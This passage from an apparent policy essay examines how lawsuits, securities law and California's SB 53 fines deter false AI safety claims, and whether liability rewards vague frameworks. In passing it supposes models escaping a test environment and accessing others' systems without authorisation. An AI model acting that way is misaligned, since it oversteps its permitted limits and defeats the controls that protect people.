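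Florida sued OpenAI in June, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The suit also names chief executive Sam Altman and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Executives who may have to pay personally have a stronger reason to ask how their staff know a claim is true, but they may also become more reluctant to say anything definite.

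### What investors can sue over

Developers take on much heavier liability when they sell shares to the public. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if the document it files for the sale misstates a material fact or leaves out one that it needed to include. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a financial reason to check the developer's safety claims before the sale.

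If a company sells 500 million shares at $50 and the price falls to $40 because a statement about its safeguards turns out to be false, investors could claim up to $5 billion. The company can reduce that amount by showing that something else caused part of the fall.

After a company has gone public, investors who sue it for fraud over its other statements must generally show that it knew the statements were false or was reckless. The SEC can also bring cases, and has done so over safety claims. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors by publicly assuring people that the 737 MAX was safe after the first crash, while knowing that a flight control system posed a continuing safety problem. In 2012 BP agreed to pay $525 million over charges that it had given investors far too low an estimate of the Deepwater Horizon leak.

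Investor-protection law is a limited check on the honesty of safety claims. It applies to a false claim only if the claim matters to investors, and some dangers to the public would barely affect a company's profits. Investors might even benefit from a lie that brings in customers, at least until someone exposes it. Lawsuits usually follow a fall in the share price, so they may come only after the harm is done.

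Companies can also protect themselves by listing everything that might go wrong. A developer might warn in a filing that its models "could" escape a test environment, which tells readers little if every rival includes the same warning. But the developer takes a legal risk if it still describes an escape only as a possibility after one has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue claims that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had misled them by leaving its risk warnings unchanged after it discovered a privacy flaw in the Google+ social network.

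### Are the penalties large enough?

With a 10% chance of detection, a $1 million fine under SB 53 has an expected cost of $100,000, so by the incentive condition it deters only lies worth less than that to the company. Even if detection were certain, a single fine would deter only lies worth less than $1 million, which any company large enough to need a framework under SB 53 earns in less than a day.

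Better whistleblower protection alone would do little to change this. If it raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, the expected cost of one false statement would rise only to $500,000. California would need to prove about 1,000 violations to deter a lie worth $100 million at a 10% chance of detection. A false statement repeated in several documents might count as several violations, but 1,000 would be hard to reach.

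The European fines come much closer. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, so even with a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost could reach €60 million. That comparison assumes the maximum fine, which regulators may rarely impose.

The penalties in California's lawsuit depend heavily on how the court counts violations. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total for both defendants would be $400,000. But California courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. If a court counted OpenAI's statements this way, the penalties could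 be very large.

California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. This would remove the gain from a false claim when the state wins, but it wouldn't be enough to deter lying if most false claims go undetected. For example, a company that makes $100 million from each of ten false claims and has to return the money from one still keeps $900 million.

Developers have reasons besides fines to avoid losing in court. A court order could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, which might delay its products and cost far more than a fine. A company found to have lied could also lose customers and staff. Even small fines may therefore have some effect because they come with an official finding, though companies can often avoid one by settling.

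As with the brokers' Y2K forms, fines for missing documents are easier to collect than fines for false ones. California's attorney general can see at once whether a developer has published a framework, but needs inside information to prove that the company isn't following it.

### Does liability reward vagueness?

Larger fines would deter more lies, but they might also discourage developers from making precise claims. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside testers and the security of model weights, but according to the California Assembly's analysis, the law does not prescribe any particular standard for these approaches. OpenAI's statement that it "may" ask outside experts for input seems to address the use of outside testers without obliging the company to ask anyone.

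Two developers with equally good safeguards could face very different fines if one makes commitments that are easier to check. Suppose the first makes 20 precise commitments, such as testing every model every 90 days, and has a 5% chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year. It should expect one breach a year. The second makes two precise commitments and words the other 18 so vaguely that it can hardly break them, so it should expect one breach in ten years. If every breach brought the maximum fine in California, the first developer would pay an average of $1 million a year and the second $100,000.

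The companies' lawyers would notice this even though the sums are small, because a breach can also bring bad publicity and other lawsuits. With European-sized fines, the difference could be hundreds of millions. The good-faith exemption doesn't solve the problem, because it covers only statements. SB 53 has no similar exemption for a company that fails to comply with its own framework, although the fine depends on the severity of the violation.

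A developer can also remove a promise from its framework before breaking it. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, so outsiders can compare the old and new texts. But the state does not have to approve the change, and a company can satisfy the rule with a poor justification.

Investor-protection law also favours vagueness. American courts often dismiss legal claims over statements such as "safety is our top priority" because no reasonable investor would rely on anything so general. A company that publishes the success rate of its jailbreak tests gives investors a number they can later try to prove wrong.

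There isn't yet good evidence of how strongly these laws have affected developers' wording. Many frameworks were vague before SB 53 existed, so liability can't be the main cause of the vagueness. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally the month after the law took effect, but the timing alone doesn't show that the law influenced the decision.

Legislators can make vagueness less rewarding by specifying what companies must report. If every developer has to publish how many jailbreaks it attempted and how many succeeded, no company can lower its legal risk by leaving the numbers out. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) goes further and argues that disclosure works only alongside enforcement and performance standards. California's earlier, vetoed bill would have set such a standard by barring the release of models that failed defined safety tests. However,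 the article's examples hold disclosure to a high standard. It notes that nutrition labels have not ended obesity, but they could still have improved some people's diets.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes the opposing case that compulsory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That pace is a good reason not to write a permanent pass mark into law, but a weaker reason not to require basic facts such as a test's date, the model version and the number of attempts, which companies could report even if the tests changed.

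A duty to report incidents also leaves developers less room for evasive wording, if the law defines an incident clearly. California could require developers to report every time one of their models accesses someone else's systems without authorisation, even if nobody is hurt. Like the EPA, it could fine a company little or nothing for reporting an incident promptly and fixing the cause, and much more if investigators find an incident that the company concealed.
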